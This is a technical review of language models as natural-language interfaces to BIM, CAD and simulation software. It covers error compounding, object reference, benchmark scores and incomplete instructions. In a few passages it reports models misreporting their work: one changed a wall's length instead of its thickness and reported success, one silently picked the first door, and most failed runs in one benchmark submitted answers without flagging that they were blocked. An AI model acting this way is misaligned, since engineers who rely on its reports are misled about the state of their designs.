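# Reliability of language models as natural-language interfaces to engineering software

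## How a sentence becomes an action in engineering software

A natural-language interface to engineering software lets a person operate a design or simulation program with ordinary sentences instead of menus and code. The user types or speaks a request, such as "add a 140 mm concrete wall with exterior insulation". A language model turns the request into a query, script or command, which the engineering software runs. Researchers have built such interfaces since the 1980s, and the early ones rejected much of what users typed. Language models accept almost any wording, so the software usually does something in response, and the user has to check whether it was the right thing.

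### The software and the ways into it

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs such as FreeCAD store shapes, often together with the dimensions that generate them. Simulation programs calculate behaviour from a description of geometry, materials and conditions. Abaqus computes stresses in solid parts, OpenFOAM computes fluid flow, and EnergyPlus computes a building's energy use. Building information modelling (BIM), the method behind programs such as Revit and Vectorworks, stores a building as typed objects with properties and relations as well as shapes. A wall, for example, has a thickness, a list of materials, a storey it belongs to and a link to the opening that a door fills. *Text2BIM* (Du, Esser and colleagues, 2024) contrasts BIM with meshes and point clouds, which capture only an object's outer surface and are therefore of limited use for later editing or analysis.

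BIM programs exchange their data through the Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), an open standard. buildingSMART, the body that develops it, supplies a schema, documentation, standard sets of properties and file formats. ISO (2024) publishes the schema as ISO 16739-1, and the 2024 edition extended its coverage of infrastructure. A schema is a machine-readable description of which fields, types and values an input may contain. Data that conform to it are schema-valid but can still be wrong. For example, buildingSMART's *IFC 4.3.2.20251201 (IFC4X3_ADD2) under development* defines a wall layer with an optional material and a thickness of zero or more, so a layer with no specified material and a thickness of 0 mm conforms.

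Other programs operate engineering software through its application programming interface (API), a set of functions with names and arguments. A language model only produces text, so it usually reaches these functions through tool calls. It writes a function's name and arguments in an agreed format, and a separate program reads that text and runs the function. *IFC-Copilot*, by Nithyanantham, Sesterhenn and colleagues, describes one such system, with 52 tools for IFC building models. Each tool has a name such as create_wall, a description in plain English, a schema for its inputs and a structured reply that reports success and the identifier of any new element. The system places all these definitions in the language model's prompt. When the language model writes a call, a server validates it and forwards it to an add-on in the 3D program Blender, which performs the operation. The language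 model then reads the reply and writes the next call or stops. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models from different companies.

A language model's output for engineering software comes in three common forms. A structured query retrieves data, such as every door on the second floor. A script is a short program, typically in Python, that can combine API functions in ways the developer did not plan for. A call to a predefined function is narrower, since the developer has already written the code and the model supplies only the arguments. In practice, the forms mix. *Towards a copilot in BIM authoring tool* (Du, Nousias and Borrmann, 2024) describes an agent built for Vectorworks that writes Python, but its prompt restricts it to a list of prepared functions and the standard library.

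Nithyanantham and colleagues compared scripts with predefined functions (tools) on 100 IFC tasks and found that the two approaches scored almost the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.0% both when writing scripts, with up to 20 rounds of execution and error messages, and when using the full set of tools. GPT 5.4 scored 82.9% with scripts and 82.4% with tools. With a single script and no feedback, Claude's score fell to 53.2% and GPT's to 73.7%. Feedback on what the output had done mattered more than the form of the output, although the tools cut the amount of text the model had to generate by more than half.

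### What a menu guarantees and a sentence does not

The dialog box for a new wall limits what the user can enter. Its thickness field accepts only a number, its material field lists only the materials in the project, and the OK button stays grey until every required field has a value. The user can still choose badly, but each value exists, has the right type and has been on the screen. A sentence offers none of these guarantees, because it can be correct English and still omit the height, name a material that the project lacks, or ask for an operation that the software does not have.

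*Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding* (Tennant, Ross and colleagues, 1983) described NLMenu, a system in which users built English sentences by picking words from menus. After each word, the system displayed only the words that its parser could accept next. Users therefore couldn't enter a sentence that the system was unable to process, and its designers put the failure rate at 0%. That rate covers only the system's ability to understand sentences, since users could still build the wrong question.

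Their motive was Tennant's 1980 evaluation of PLANES, an interface to a database of aircraft maintenance records. PLANES failed to understand about a third of users' queries, according to the patent for the menu system, *Menu-based natural language understanding system* on Google Patents, and users could not tell why. Some queries were phrased in ways the grammar did not cover, which Tennant and colleagues call a limit of linguistic coverage. Other queries were for information the database lacked, a limit of conceptual coverage, and users kept rephrasing them although no wording would have worked.

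Language models have removed most of the linguistic limit. The conceptual limit remains, because create_wall accepts only the arguments its developer gave it. This limit is now harder to see, because a language model can respond to an unsupported request with the nearest available call, where a 1980s parser returned an error message.

### From grammars to agents

The first generation of interfaces relied on hand-written rules. Ballard (1988), reviewing *A Natural Language Interface for Computer-Aided Design*, describes Tariq Samad's Cleopatra, a 7,000-line Lisp program for answering questions about circuit designs, such as the voltage at one point between two events elsewhere in the circuit. Later systems for BIM added ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. One of the last of these systems appeared in April 2023 in *Leveraging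 Natural Language Processing for Automated Information Inquiry from Building Information Models* (Nabavi, Ramaji and colleagues, 2023). It used a trained classifier to find the type of question, grammatical analysis to extract keywords, an ontology to expand them into related terms, and the API of the program Navisworks to fetch the answer. The same month, *BIM-GPT* (Zheng and Fischer, 2023) replaced most of these components with prompts to a GPT model, which classified 83.5% of test queries correctly with no examples and 99.5% when the prompts included 2% of the dataset. Both systems only read building models. From 2024 on, agents such as the Vectorworks one wrote and ran code that changed the models, which raised the stakes because an error could now alter the design itself.

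### One request through six steps

*A Generalized LLM-Augmented BIM Framework* (Lee, Jang and Hyun, 2024) divides the path from sentence to result into six steps: interpret, fill, match, structure, execute and check. The language model generally handles interpreting, filling and structuring, both the model and the BIM software take part in matching and checking, and the software alone executes. Steps can overlap or be skipped; rotating an object by 90 degrees, for example, needs no filling. The paper demonstrates the framework with NADIA-S, a speech-driven assistant for wall details in Revit 2024 that used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. One test prompt asked for a reinforced concrete wall with exterior insulation and a minimum thickness of 140 mm, similar to the request at the start of this section. The field names below come from NADIA-S, and the layer values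 are illustrative.

The **Interpret** step identifies the task and the information in the sentence. The result might be a task, creating a wall, with three properties: concrete as the structural material, a thickness of 140 mm, and exterior insulation. An error is already possible because the sentence doesn't specify whether 140 mm is the thickness of the concrete or of all the layers together. In IFC, software calculates the total thickness by adding up the layers, as the US National Institute of Building Sciences (NIBS) documents in its version of the schema. Builders would normally mean the concrete, but a language model could apply the number to the whole wall without misreading any word.

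The **fill** step supplies what the sentence leaves out, either from the language model's training or by asking the user. In this example, the missing details are the insulation material and thickness, the finishes on both faces, and the wall's height and location. Suppose the language model adds 100 mm of mineral wool, 10 mm of render outside and 12.5 mm of gypsum board inside. The record now holds four layers totalling 262.5 mm, of which the user specified 140 mm. The typical error is a plausible value that the user would have rejected. Unless the program marks the values it added, nothing distinguishes them from the user's own. If the interpretation step had assigned the 140 mm to the whole wall, the same additions would leave 17.5 mm for the concrete.

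Software defaults can also fill in missing details. In Du and colleagues' toolset for Vectorworks, the function that creates a whole building requires only a floor plan. It uses preset values for storey height, number of storeys and wall styles if the script omits them.

The **match** step replaces the user's words in the record with the software's terms. "Concrete" must become one particular material in the project's library, and "exterior insulation" must become a layer with an insulating function on the outer side. The typical error is choosing a similar but wrong entry, such as a lightweight concrete when the user meant ordinary reinforced concrete.

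**Structure** puts the record into a form that software can parse. NADIA-S combined this step with matching in a single instruction, which asked for JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, with exact values, no units, and the layers in order from exterior to interior. For the example wall:

```
{ "wall_detail_name": "Concrete 140, exterior insulation",
  "layers": [
    { "material": "Render", "layer_type": "Finish",
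      "thermal_conductivity": 0.9, "thickness": 10 },
    { "material": "Mineral wool", "layer_type": "Insulation",
      "thermal_conductivity": 0.035, "thickness": 100 },
    { "material": "Reinforced concrete", "layer_type": "Structure",
      "thermal_conductivity": 2.3, "thickness": 140 },
    { "material": "Gypsum board", "layer_type": "Finish",
      "thermal_conductivity": 0.25, "thickness": 12.5 } ] }
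```

Only the name field contains the word "exterior", and the name is just a label. The mineral wool's position in the list puts the insulation on the outside, as the user asked. Reversing the list would move the insulation to the inside, but the file would still be valid. Techniques that force a language model's output to follow a schema prevent errors such as a missing bracket, but they don't prevent a reversed list.

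In the **execute** step, the system passes the file to Revit, which reads the parameters and runs a function the developers wrote in advance. This adds a new wall type to the project and, if the system also places it, a wall. A run can stop after creating the type but before drawing the wall. It can also finish with a correct file but an incorrect wall. For instance, under buildingSMART's specification, IFC stacks layers in a stated direction from a reference line, so four layers in the right order still end up back to front if that direction points into the room.

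**Check** compares the outcome with requirements, using a few simple rules, a database of design standards, or a separate compliance program. The output is a pass or a list of violations. Lee and colleagues applied two rules, and NADIA-S met both every time because the program repeated the execution step until the wall passed. One rule tested for the requested structural material. The other, labeled minimum structural thickness, required a concrete exterior wall to be over 100 mm thick. A 110 mm wall would pass even though the user asked for 140 mm. If the rule measures the whole wall, even the version with 17.5 mm of concrete passes, because the check repeats the ambiguity that caused the error. Neither rule checked which side the insulation was on.

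### Three properties of a reliable interface

An interface that alters designs is reliable if it leaves the building model, CAD model or simulation in the state the user wanted, gives the same result each time for the same request, and makes its failures visible. These properties are separate, and an interface can have any one without the others. For example, an interface that always wrongly puts the insulation indoors is repeatable, and one that gets most walls right may not show which ones it got wrong.

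Fidelity, the agreement between the result and the request, depends on the finished file. *BIM-Edit* (2026), a benchmark for changes to IFC building models, therefore assesses the geometry, topology and semantics of the final file rather than stopping at the tool calls that produced it. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 100 single actions. When the task is to put a door in a wall, its test script checks for the door, its location and dimensions, and an opening that cuts the wall and that the door fills. In results from November 2026, the best language model scored 50.2%. This is the average share of criteria satisfied per task, not the share of tasks completed entirely correctly. Scores also vary widely by type of action. *BIBIMBAP*'s best model reached 81.1% on creating elements and 18.9% on deleting them, according to *Learning to Edit IFC Building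 Models* (2026).

Measuring repeatability requires running each task several times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate it from each task's success rate p as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. A task that succeeds or fails in all five of its runs scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. They tested 15 language models on general assistant and customer-service tasks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them had low consistency, even with the setting for random variation at zero wherever a model allowed it. The paper's definition of reliability excludes accuracy, which is sensible for measurement because it shows whether reliability improves when accuracy does (it improved only a little). But a model that consistently produces the wrong wall is no use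 to an engineer, so this report's definition includes fidelity.

Language models can solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In *APIFlow-Bench*, released in July 2026, Wan, Nourian and colleagues ran 19 language models five times on each of 467 tasks made of API calls. Across the models, the share of tasks solved at least once ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The second measure matters more when each attempt changes something, since a failed attempt on a live building model leaves unwanted changes in it.

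Visibility is the least developed of the three. The tools in *APIFlow-Bench* included one for asking a question and one for reporting that the job was blocked. On the longest tasks, excluding those that no language model passed, Wan and colleagues counted 219 failed runs. Only seven had used either tool, and the rest submitted an answer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They found that in 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. None of these tasks involved engineering software, so the percentages do not carry over, but there is no obvious reason why agents would report problems more readily when using a CAD program.

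### How errors at each step add up

If each of the six steps is right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole sequence is right with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735,

or about 74%. Roughly one request in four goes wrong somewhere, although every step looks good by itself. To get the whole sequence to 95%, each step would have to be right a little over 99.1% of the time.

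Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent, and the result can be too high or too low if they aren't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one coin toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds, so each has a success rate of one half. If both succeed on heads, the pair succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. Multiplication gives one quarter in both cases. For six steps at 95%, multiplication gives 74%, but the true figure could lie anywhere from 70%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 95%, if they all fail together. The 74% is exact, even without independence, if each step's 95% is measured only on runs in which every earlier step succeeded, rather than by testing the step in isolation.

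In tests, language models have completed chains of API calls more often than multiplying their single-step success rates would predict. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which would imply about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. They offer two explanations. A model that handles the early part of a task tends to handle the rest, so failures cluster in the same runs. The grading also checks only the final result and the steps it depends on, so other errors are not counted. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It warns that the alternative is no less of a problem, since runs tend either to go well or to fail badly for reasons nobody can yet predict.

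Unlike the other five steps, the last one, a check, can undo earlier errors. If each of the first five steps succeeds 95% of the time, together they succeed 77% of the time. A check that never rejects a good wall, catches half of the bad ones and triggers one fresh attempt raises the total to about 86%, provided the second attempt does not repeat the first mistake. The check has to compare the result with the user's sentence, because later steps can carry an early error through unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In the wall example, the early fault is the reading of "140 mm", which every later step can handle flawlessly. A check of the finished JSON alone would miss this fault because the wall is internally consistent.

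## Identifying the operation and the object the user means

The wall request in the six-step example was for something new, so the language model did not have to search the building model. A request to change an existing object requires that search. In "move the window left of the door up by 0.5 m", the language model has to identify an operation (move), a target (one particular window) and parameter values (upward, 0.5 m). Command interpretation means identifying all three. The language model can misread the sentence or fail to find the right object, and these two failures need different remedies.

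### From a sentence to a record

Older research on dialogue systems calls the operation the intent and the remaining details the slots. Earlier BIM interfaces, such as the one by Nabavi and colleagues, often extracted them in separate stages. *Text-to-structure interpretation of user requests in BIM interaction* (2025) presents T2S4BIM, in which a language model converts the request into one structured record that holds both intent and slots. Extracting them together makes sense because the operation determines what a value means: 3 m is a distance in "move the wall 3 m" and a dimension in "make the wall 3 m high". For the window request, a record of this kind might look as follows (the field names are illustrative):

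```
{ "operation": "move",
  "target": { "type": "window", "reference": "left of the door" },
  "values": { "direction": "up", "distance_m": 0.5 } }
```

Identifying the operation and the object doesn't require a large model. In the T2S4BIM experiments, the older and smaller T5 and FLAN-T5 performed about as well as Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and were more efficient. A Revit plug-in carries out the action the model identifies, such as changing an object's properties.

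General-purpose language models can produce such records from a prompt alone. The prompt in *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (2026) asks for a JSON object with one of four task types, such as a question about the building model or a check against rules. The target must come from a list of eight, including stair, door, room and fire compartment. Short lists make the choice easier, but a question about a window has no valid target, so the old conceptual limit remains. Values are harder because they rarely come from a short list. Zheng and Fischer found in 2023 that their GPT model picked intents, object categories and parameters from fixed labels much more reliably than it predicted specific values from a large range.

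The window record represents the sentence correctly, but its target is still a phrase. The software needs an identifier, which only the building model contains.

### Three ways to refer to an object

Suppose a building's south wall runs from west to east, with a door centred 4 m from its western end and windows centred at 2 m and 6 m.

A direct reference gives the object's identifier. The script looks it up and gets one element or an error, so there is nothing to interpret. Few people would type a 22-character IFC identifier, but an interface can insert it when the user clicks the object.

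A topological reference identifies an object by its relations to other objects. To resolve "the wall that hosts this window", the script starts from the selected window, follows one IFC relation to the opening that the window fills, and then another to the wall that the opening cuts. This takes two lookups and no measurement, but it only works if the file contains the relations, and many files don't. *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* used 13 real projects for testing, and eight of them had no record of which walls bound which rooms. One project had 259 windows and no openings, so the two lookups would find nothing.

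To resolve a spatial reference such as "the window left of the door", the script has to fetch the coordinates, choose a viewpoint and compare positions. Either window can be a correct reading, because a person outside facing north has the 2 m window on the left, while a person inside facing south has the 6 m window on the left.

If a third window is added at 1 m, two windows are left of the door when viewed from outside, and the phrase fits both. The nearer one is the better guess, but the wording doesn't establish which one the user means, so a program should count the matches before it changes anything. In one published run, GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a script that searched for a wall by its neighbours and returned an error unless exactly one wall qualified. A model may not take this precaution. When Kujat and colleagues asked for the door that people would perceive as the entrance, GPT-5.4 searched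 the doors for a keyword that would identify it, found none and returned the first door in the list. That door happened to be the right one, so the test counted the answer as correct.

Some tests contain references that fit two objects. One task from Kujat and colleagues is to remove a wall that touches two others, but two walls fit that description. *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* reports that two models' results scored 50% and 0% on this task, although a BIM practitioner judged both acceptable. In another case, the practitioner and an automatic checker identified different walls as "the wall on your right" along a route.

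### Objects that the CAD file does not contain

Finding the object the user means is easier in BIM, where the file stores a window as an object of type "window". Many CAD programs store a part as faces, edges and vertices, with no object called "slot" for a command to act on. The program must first recognise which faces make up the slot, and the correct set of faces can depend on the command, since one face may belong to several features.

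*Semantic Direct Modeling* (Zou and Liu, 2025) describes a speech-driven system for the CAD program Siemens NX that uses two models. A Llama model extracts the feature type, the operations and their parameters from the transcribed command, writes them as JSON, and checks the result against the command. A separate neural network then uses the feature type and the part's geometry to list the faces that belong to the feature.

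Llama produced correct records for 39 of 40 commands when the prompt led it through these steps with CAD terms and examples. With a simple prompt, it produced six correct records, none of them for the 30 complex commands, so most of the gain came from instructions rather than from a better model. The face-finding network listed exactly the right faces for 99.2% of features in one set of synthetic parts and 96.7% in a harder set.

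Neither figure covers the choice between several slots on the same part. The system leaves that to the user, who clicks on a face of the intended feature, and the network works outwards from that face. Zou and Liu also report that the language model handled spatial phrases poorly, such as a command to move a hole to the upper left corner of the body, because it had no direct access to the state of the part. A single click replaces the hardest kind of reference with a direct one, which seems worthwhile for anyone already at a screen.

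### BIM-Edit: the same edit in three wordings

The most detailed evidence on references in BIM comes from *BIM-Edit*, which appeared in June 2026. It contains 108 edits to IFC building models, split evenly between creating, changing and deleting walls, slabs, rooms, doors, windows and columns. Each edit has a direct, a spatial and a topological wording, which makes 324 tasks. For an edit that shortens a wall by 2.1 m, the direct wording gives the wall's identifier, the spatial wording describes the wall on the right after entering a certain room through a certain door, and the topological wording describes the wall that bounds only two named rooms. Half of the tasks use small scenes averaging 21 elements, and half use house-like models averaging 615.

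Seven language models attempted every task with a single tool, which ran their Python code on the file. They could call it up to 20 times, first to inspect the building model and then to edit it. The instructions told them to use sensible defaults and never to ask for confirmation, and they were judged only on the saved file.

The evaluator compares the edited part of that file with a reference file made by a person, and gives three scores between 0 and 1:

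- Geometry is exp(−5d/D). Here d is the median distance between points sampled from the edited surfaces in the two files, and D is the diagonal of a box around both.
- Semantics gives half the credit for the right class, such as wall or door, and half for the share of relevant properties that match.
- Topology is 0.3 × F1 for the edited elements plus 0.7 × F1 for the edited relations. F1 combines the share of the model's changes that were right with the share of the required changes that it made.

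The final score is the plain average of the three. A task counts as solved only if each score reaches 98%.

| Language model | Average score | Geometry | Semantics | Topology | Solved, all tasks | Solved, direct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 49.5 | 68.9 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.6 | 59.2 | 35.9 | 47.8 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 46.2 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
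| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9 | 50.1 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 34.8 | 43.9 | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 39.8 | 45.2 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.5 | 44.9 | 29.9 | 37.8 | 0.9% | 2.8% |

### Why 49.5% and 3.4% can both be true

Unlike the solve rate, the average gives partial credit. Suppose an edit has perfect geometry and semantics and makes three of the four required changes to relations, with no incorrect changes. Its F1 for relations is 0.857, its topology score is 0.90 and its average is 96.7%, but the task is unsolved. Similarly, in one published run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly lengthened a wall to 10.852 m but didn't revisit the wall's connections to its neighbours. It scored 100% for geometry, 100% for semantics and 47% for topology, for an average of 82%.

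Edits that an engineer would discard also receive partial credit. When asked to make a wall 0.24 m thick, GPT-5.4 Pro found the right wall from a topological description but changed its length from 4.45 m to 0.24 m instead of changing its thickness. It reported the job as done, and the average score was 70%.

Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 98% on geometry in 40.7% of tasks, on semantics in 35.8% and on topology in 14.5%, but it reached 98% on all three in only 1.5%. If the three results were independent, the joint rate would be about 2.1% (0.407 × 0.358 × 0.145). The lower actual rate is odd, because a correct edit should pass all three at once, which would push the joint rate well above the product.

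The scoring of deletions may explain part of this. *BIM-Edit* states that a correct deletion earns full marks for semantics. But when *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* reconstructed the evaluator from published scores, the best fit gave a correct deletion full marks for geometry and zero for semantics. The reconstructed rule predicts the official score of 67% that GPT-5.4 Pro received for a deletion the practitioner accepted. If that rule is right, no model could be scored as solving any of the 108 deletion tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus's 11 solved tasks would be 5.1% of the remaining 216, which is still very low.

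### Why the wording hardly moved the averages

Within each type of operation, average scores were similar for direct, spatial and topological wordings, and the indirect wordings (spatial and topological) occasionally scored higher. One reason is that the models used more output tokens on indirect tasks, about 9,900 for a topological task and 11,400 for a spatial one, compared with 6,200 for a direct one. This suggests that much of the extra output went into searching for the object.

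The scoring probably also hides some failed searches. For a change to an existing element, the evaluator compares the final state of the intended element in both files. A wall that should have moved slightly but didn't still has the right class, most of the right properties and nearly the right position. It also gets full marks for topology if the edit required no new relations. In one such task, GPT-5.4 Pro left the file unchanged and scored 81%. A model that edits the wrong wall can keep much of the same credit, so the average score is a poor measure of whether the model found the right one.

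The solve rate is more sensitive to wording. Together, the seven models solved 24 of 756 tasks with direct wording (3.2%) and 14 of 1,512 with spatial or topological wording (0.9%). Some of the difference is unrelated to finding the object, because the direct versions also reveal more of what has to be done. The direct request to delete one wall lists the three walls, three rooms and two openings whose relations need cleaning up, while the spatial version only describes the wall.

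In *BIM-Edit*, the models failed about 97% of the direct tasks, even though these tasks gave the target's identifier and listed the dependent elements. The models therefore failed mostly at carrying out the edit, not at resolving ambiguity in the request.

The tests by Kujat and colleagues show a clear effect of wording on average scores. They build each prompt from an operator, an operand and two kinds of specifier. Replacing "with this identifier" with "parallel to the wall with this identifier" turns a direct task into a spatial one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% on direct tasks, 63.9% on spatial tasks and 53.1% on topological tasks. GPT-5.4's scores fell much further, from 62.2% on direct tasks to 42.1% on spatial and 20.6% on topological ones. But each category contains a different set of only 20 tasks, and a quarter of these are questions, which can require only finding the right element.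 *BIM-Edit* isolates the effect of wording better because the reference result is the same in all three versions.

### Objections to the 3.4%

*BIM-Edit* has one reference file per task, so a valid alternative edit can lose marks. A second author checked every task for ambiguity, but some cases remain hard to judge. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved a window by adding the requested 1 m to the y coordinate of its opening. It scored zero on all three measures because the window was somewhere else in the reference file. *BIM-Edit* describes the result as matching the prompt, but the coordinate was local, so the window may have moved in the wrong direction.

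The 98% threshold is strict. For geometry, it allows a median error of about 0.4% of the diagonal, or 2 cm when the diagonal is 5 m. For semantics, one wrong property in ten lowers the score to 95%. Some unsolved edits would be usable after a small correction, but *BIM-Edit* has no full sensitivity analysis to show how many. Still, the best models reached the threshold for topology alone in under 30% of tasks, so near misses on a single measure can't account for most failures.

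Claude Sonnet 4.6 used up its 20 calls in 46.0% of tasks and might have solved more with a higher limit. The two GPT models never reached the limit, so it does not explain why they solved only 1.2% and 0.6% of tasks. The agents also had no documentation search or ready-made editing functions, so the scores are a baseline and only weak evidence of what a finished product could do.

A single success rate for "language models editing BIM" depends mostly on the choice of test, including how it is graded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, reached 86.0% by writing scripts in tests by Nithyanantham and colleagues, who also worked on *BIM-Edit*. Of their 100 tasks, 44 only retrieved information, and test scripts gave each result full, half or no credit instead of comparing it with a reference file.

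### Later scores

Results from November 2026 are higher, though not by much on the same benchmark. *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* trained Qwen3.5-27B on edits that had passed automatic checks and raised its *BIM-Edit* average from 35.3 to 56.9, above the 49.5 reported in June. The comparison is approximate because the reconstructed evaluator came within about three points of the published averages but differed by about 20 points on individual tasks. Better tools did not clearly help without training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 41.6 with 28 ready-made functions for inspecting and editing files.

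The same paper's own test has 1,990 tasks on the 13 real projects. An edit must leave the file valid, make the requested change, update dependent elements to match and change nothing else, and any edit that does so passes. With the 28 functions, the open-weight model Kimi K3 passed 88.0% of tasks without further training, and the trained Qwen model passed 91.8%. Models can therefore make fully correct edits when the tools are good and the grading accepts alternatives.

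The gap between the models grew with the number of other elements that had to change along with the target. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 85.8% of tasks that touched a single element, but only 13.0% of those that required moving a wall and making the adjoining rooms follow. Kimi K3's pass rate fell from 92.5% to 74.0%. The instructions stated that the rooms must follow, so the models did not have to infer this. The trained Qwen model passed all 100 of these wall moves, but its training tasks used the same templates, and nobody has yet tested it on kinds of edit it was not trained on.

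## Instructions with missing, vague or conflicting information

A language model can choose the right operation and object but still lack a value it needs. Kujat and colleagues found that models often completed simple actions on building models when the request gave the parameters explicitly, but frequently failed when they had to calculate something in several steps. A request to put a door in the middle of a wall requires a small calculation, because the model must work out the door's coordinate from the wall's length. Engineers also write requests that leave out a value that cannot be calculated from the request and the file.

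### Four defects

Software needs one value for each parameter of an operation, but an instruction can restrict the acceptable values a lot, a little or, if it omits the value, not at all. *DrafterBench* (Li, Dong and Shao, 2025) gives the example "add the missing dimension", which doesn't specify the number. A drafter could measure the line and write down the result, but if the drawing is out of scale, the builder will work from a wrong figure.

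A vague value narrows the choice to a range without exact limits. For example, "move the table a little to the left" specifies the direction but gives only a rough idea of the distance. Most users would accept a shift of 5 mm or 10 mm, but no user would accept one that moved the table off the sheet.

No design can satisfy conflicting values. Suppose a user asks for a slot 12 mm wide with fully rounded ends of 5 mm radius. A fully rounded end has a radius of half the width, so either the radius should be 6 mm or the width should be 10 mm. Both numbers are precise, and the conflict is apparent only when they are checked against the geometry. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), which deals with generating CAD models from text, includes conflicting values among the ambiguities that require asking the user.

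The fourth defect is an unstated company practice. After deleting lines from a drawing, a skilled drafter saves the result as a new file, named according to the company's rules. The people giving the instructions rarely mention this because every drafter in the office knows it. A language model cannot tell from "Delete the lines in the box" that a step is missing, however carefully it reads the instruction. Default units are another such convention. A company can write these practices down once, in the prompt or in the function that saves the file, whereas omitted, vague and conflicting values need a decision each time they occur.

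Some gaps are harmless, because every plausible way of filling them leads to an acceptable result. *Consequence-guided clarification* (2026) measured how often this happens in topology optimisation, which computes where a structural part needs material. It rebuilt 36 tasks from incompletely specified examples in research papers and listed several readings of each. The design for the default reading was acceptable under every listed reading in ten tasks, and failed under at least one in the other 26. The count of 26 excludes gaps in load direction and the amount of material, which users are always asked to specify, so it probably understates how often a gap in the original examples mattered.

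### A wall for Alaska

Lee and colleagues illustrate the fill step of their framework with the request "Create an exterior wall for Alaska," which gives no layers or thicknesses. The language model has to infer the climate, recall how people build walls in that climate, and choose a material and thickness for each layer. Asking the user for each value would defeat the purpose, because the user wants the model to make those choices. Lee and colleagues call this role a design consultant, as opposed to a design assistant, which turns the architect's stated intentions into commands.

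Whether a missing value is a defect in an instruction depends on who is supposed to supply it, and the wording alone doesn't always make that clear. An engineer who writes "add the missing dimension" usually has one number in mind, or has to take responsibility for one, while an architect who asks for an Alaskan wall may have no thickness in mind.

Even when the user has delegated the choice, some answers are much worse than others. Take the four-layer wall from the first section, with 100 mm of mineral wool. The thermal resistance of a layer is its thickness in metres divided by its conductivity, and the resistances add up:

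0.010/0.9 + 0.100/0.035 + 0.140/2.3 + 0.0125/0.25 + 0.17 ≈ 3.15 m²K/W,

where the 0.17 is a standard allowance for the air at the two surfaces. The heat loss per square metre is the temperature difference divided by this sum. With 20 °C indoors, the wall loses about 9.5 W per square metre when it is −10 °C outside and about 19 W when it is −40 °C. To keep the loss at 9.5 W in the colder case, the wall would need about 210 mm of mineral wool. Both temperatures are realistic for Alaska, since winters in Fairbanks are far colder than in Juneau on the southern coast. "Alaska" is therefore a vague value too, and a model that settles on one climate has made a decision the architect might want to see.

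The evidence that language models fill such gaps well is thin. NADIA, the predecessor of Lee and colleagues' NADIA-S, scored 98.54% as a design consultant and 83.33% as a design assistant. The consultant role, which involves filling gaps, may have scored higher because many walls are acceptable when the user hasn't asked for a particular one. The test of NADIA-S used eight prompts that combined concrete or timber, exterior or interior insulation, and two minimum thicknesses. None specified a climate. The automatic checks ignored insulation, so a wall meant for Alaska with only 20 mm of insulation would have passed.

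### How DrafterBench tests incomplete instructions

Engineers can leave less to the model when revising drawings, because they usually want one specific change. Li and colleagues chose this task after interviewing more than ten North American construction companies, which described it as laborious, low-skilled and in need of automation. In the workflow the researchers envisage, an engineer writes instructions on a PDF drawing and draws boxes around the places to change. A program extracts the instructions, and a language model writes one Python script to carry them out. The model can't ask questions or look at the result. A person inspects the revised file at the end, but *DrafterBench* tests only the script.

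The authors collected over 100 real revision files from design firms and construction companies and derived 12 types of task from them. These cover four operations (adding, changing content, changing format, and a group made up of moving, rotating and scaling) on three kinds of object (text, tables, and drawn lines such as reinforcing bars). Each type comes in every combination of five two-way settings:

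- structured or unstructured language
- one object or several
- one operation per object or several
- precise or vague values
- complete or incomplete information

There are five tasks for each of the 12 × 2⁵ combinations, or 1,920 in total. Some examples are synthetic because the real files didn't supply enough, and people checked the candidates.

The language model receives descriptions of the relevant functions, from a set of 46, and a prompt specifying which missing details it may fill in. To add text, it needs the file, the page, the box number and the text. If any of these is missing, the script must skip that task and call a function to log what is missing. The model may choose the font or colour. To move a table, it needs a direction but may assume the distance, so it should carry out "move the table a little to the left" but log the missing direction for "move the table". When editing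 the contents of text and tables, the model must also log any necessary value that the instruction gives only vaguely.

These prompts also state the office practices, such as adding "_updated" to the old file name when saving. The results therefore show how well models follow written practices, but not whether they know unwritten ones. The tasks have no category for conflicting values, although two of the prompts contain conflicting rules. Their rules for moving text and tables list the direction of a rotation as necessary information that the model must not assume, but later define a rotation without a direction as clockwise. A model that receives "rotate the table 45 degrees" can't obey both rules.

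For grading, Li and colleagues replaced the drawing functions with functions that have the same names and arguments but only record each call and its arguments, without changing the PDF. The grader compares this record with a reference sequence of operations. Checking the finished drawing would be less reliable, because a script can perform an unnecessary operation that leaves no visible trace.

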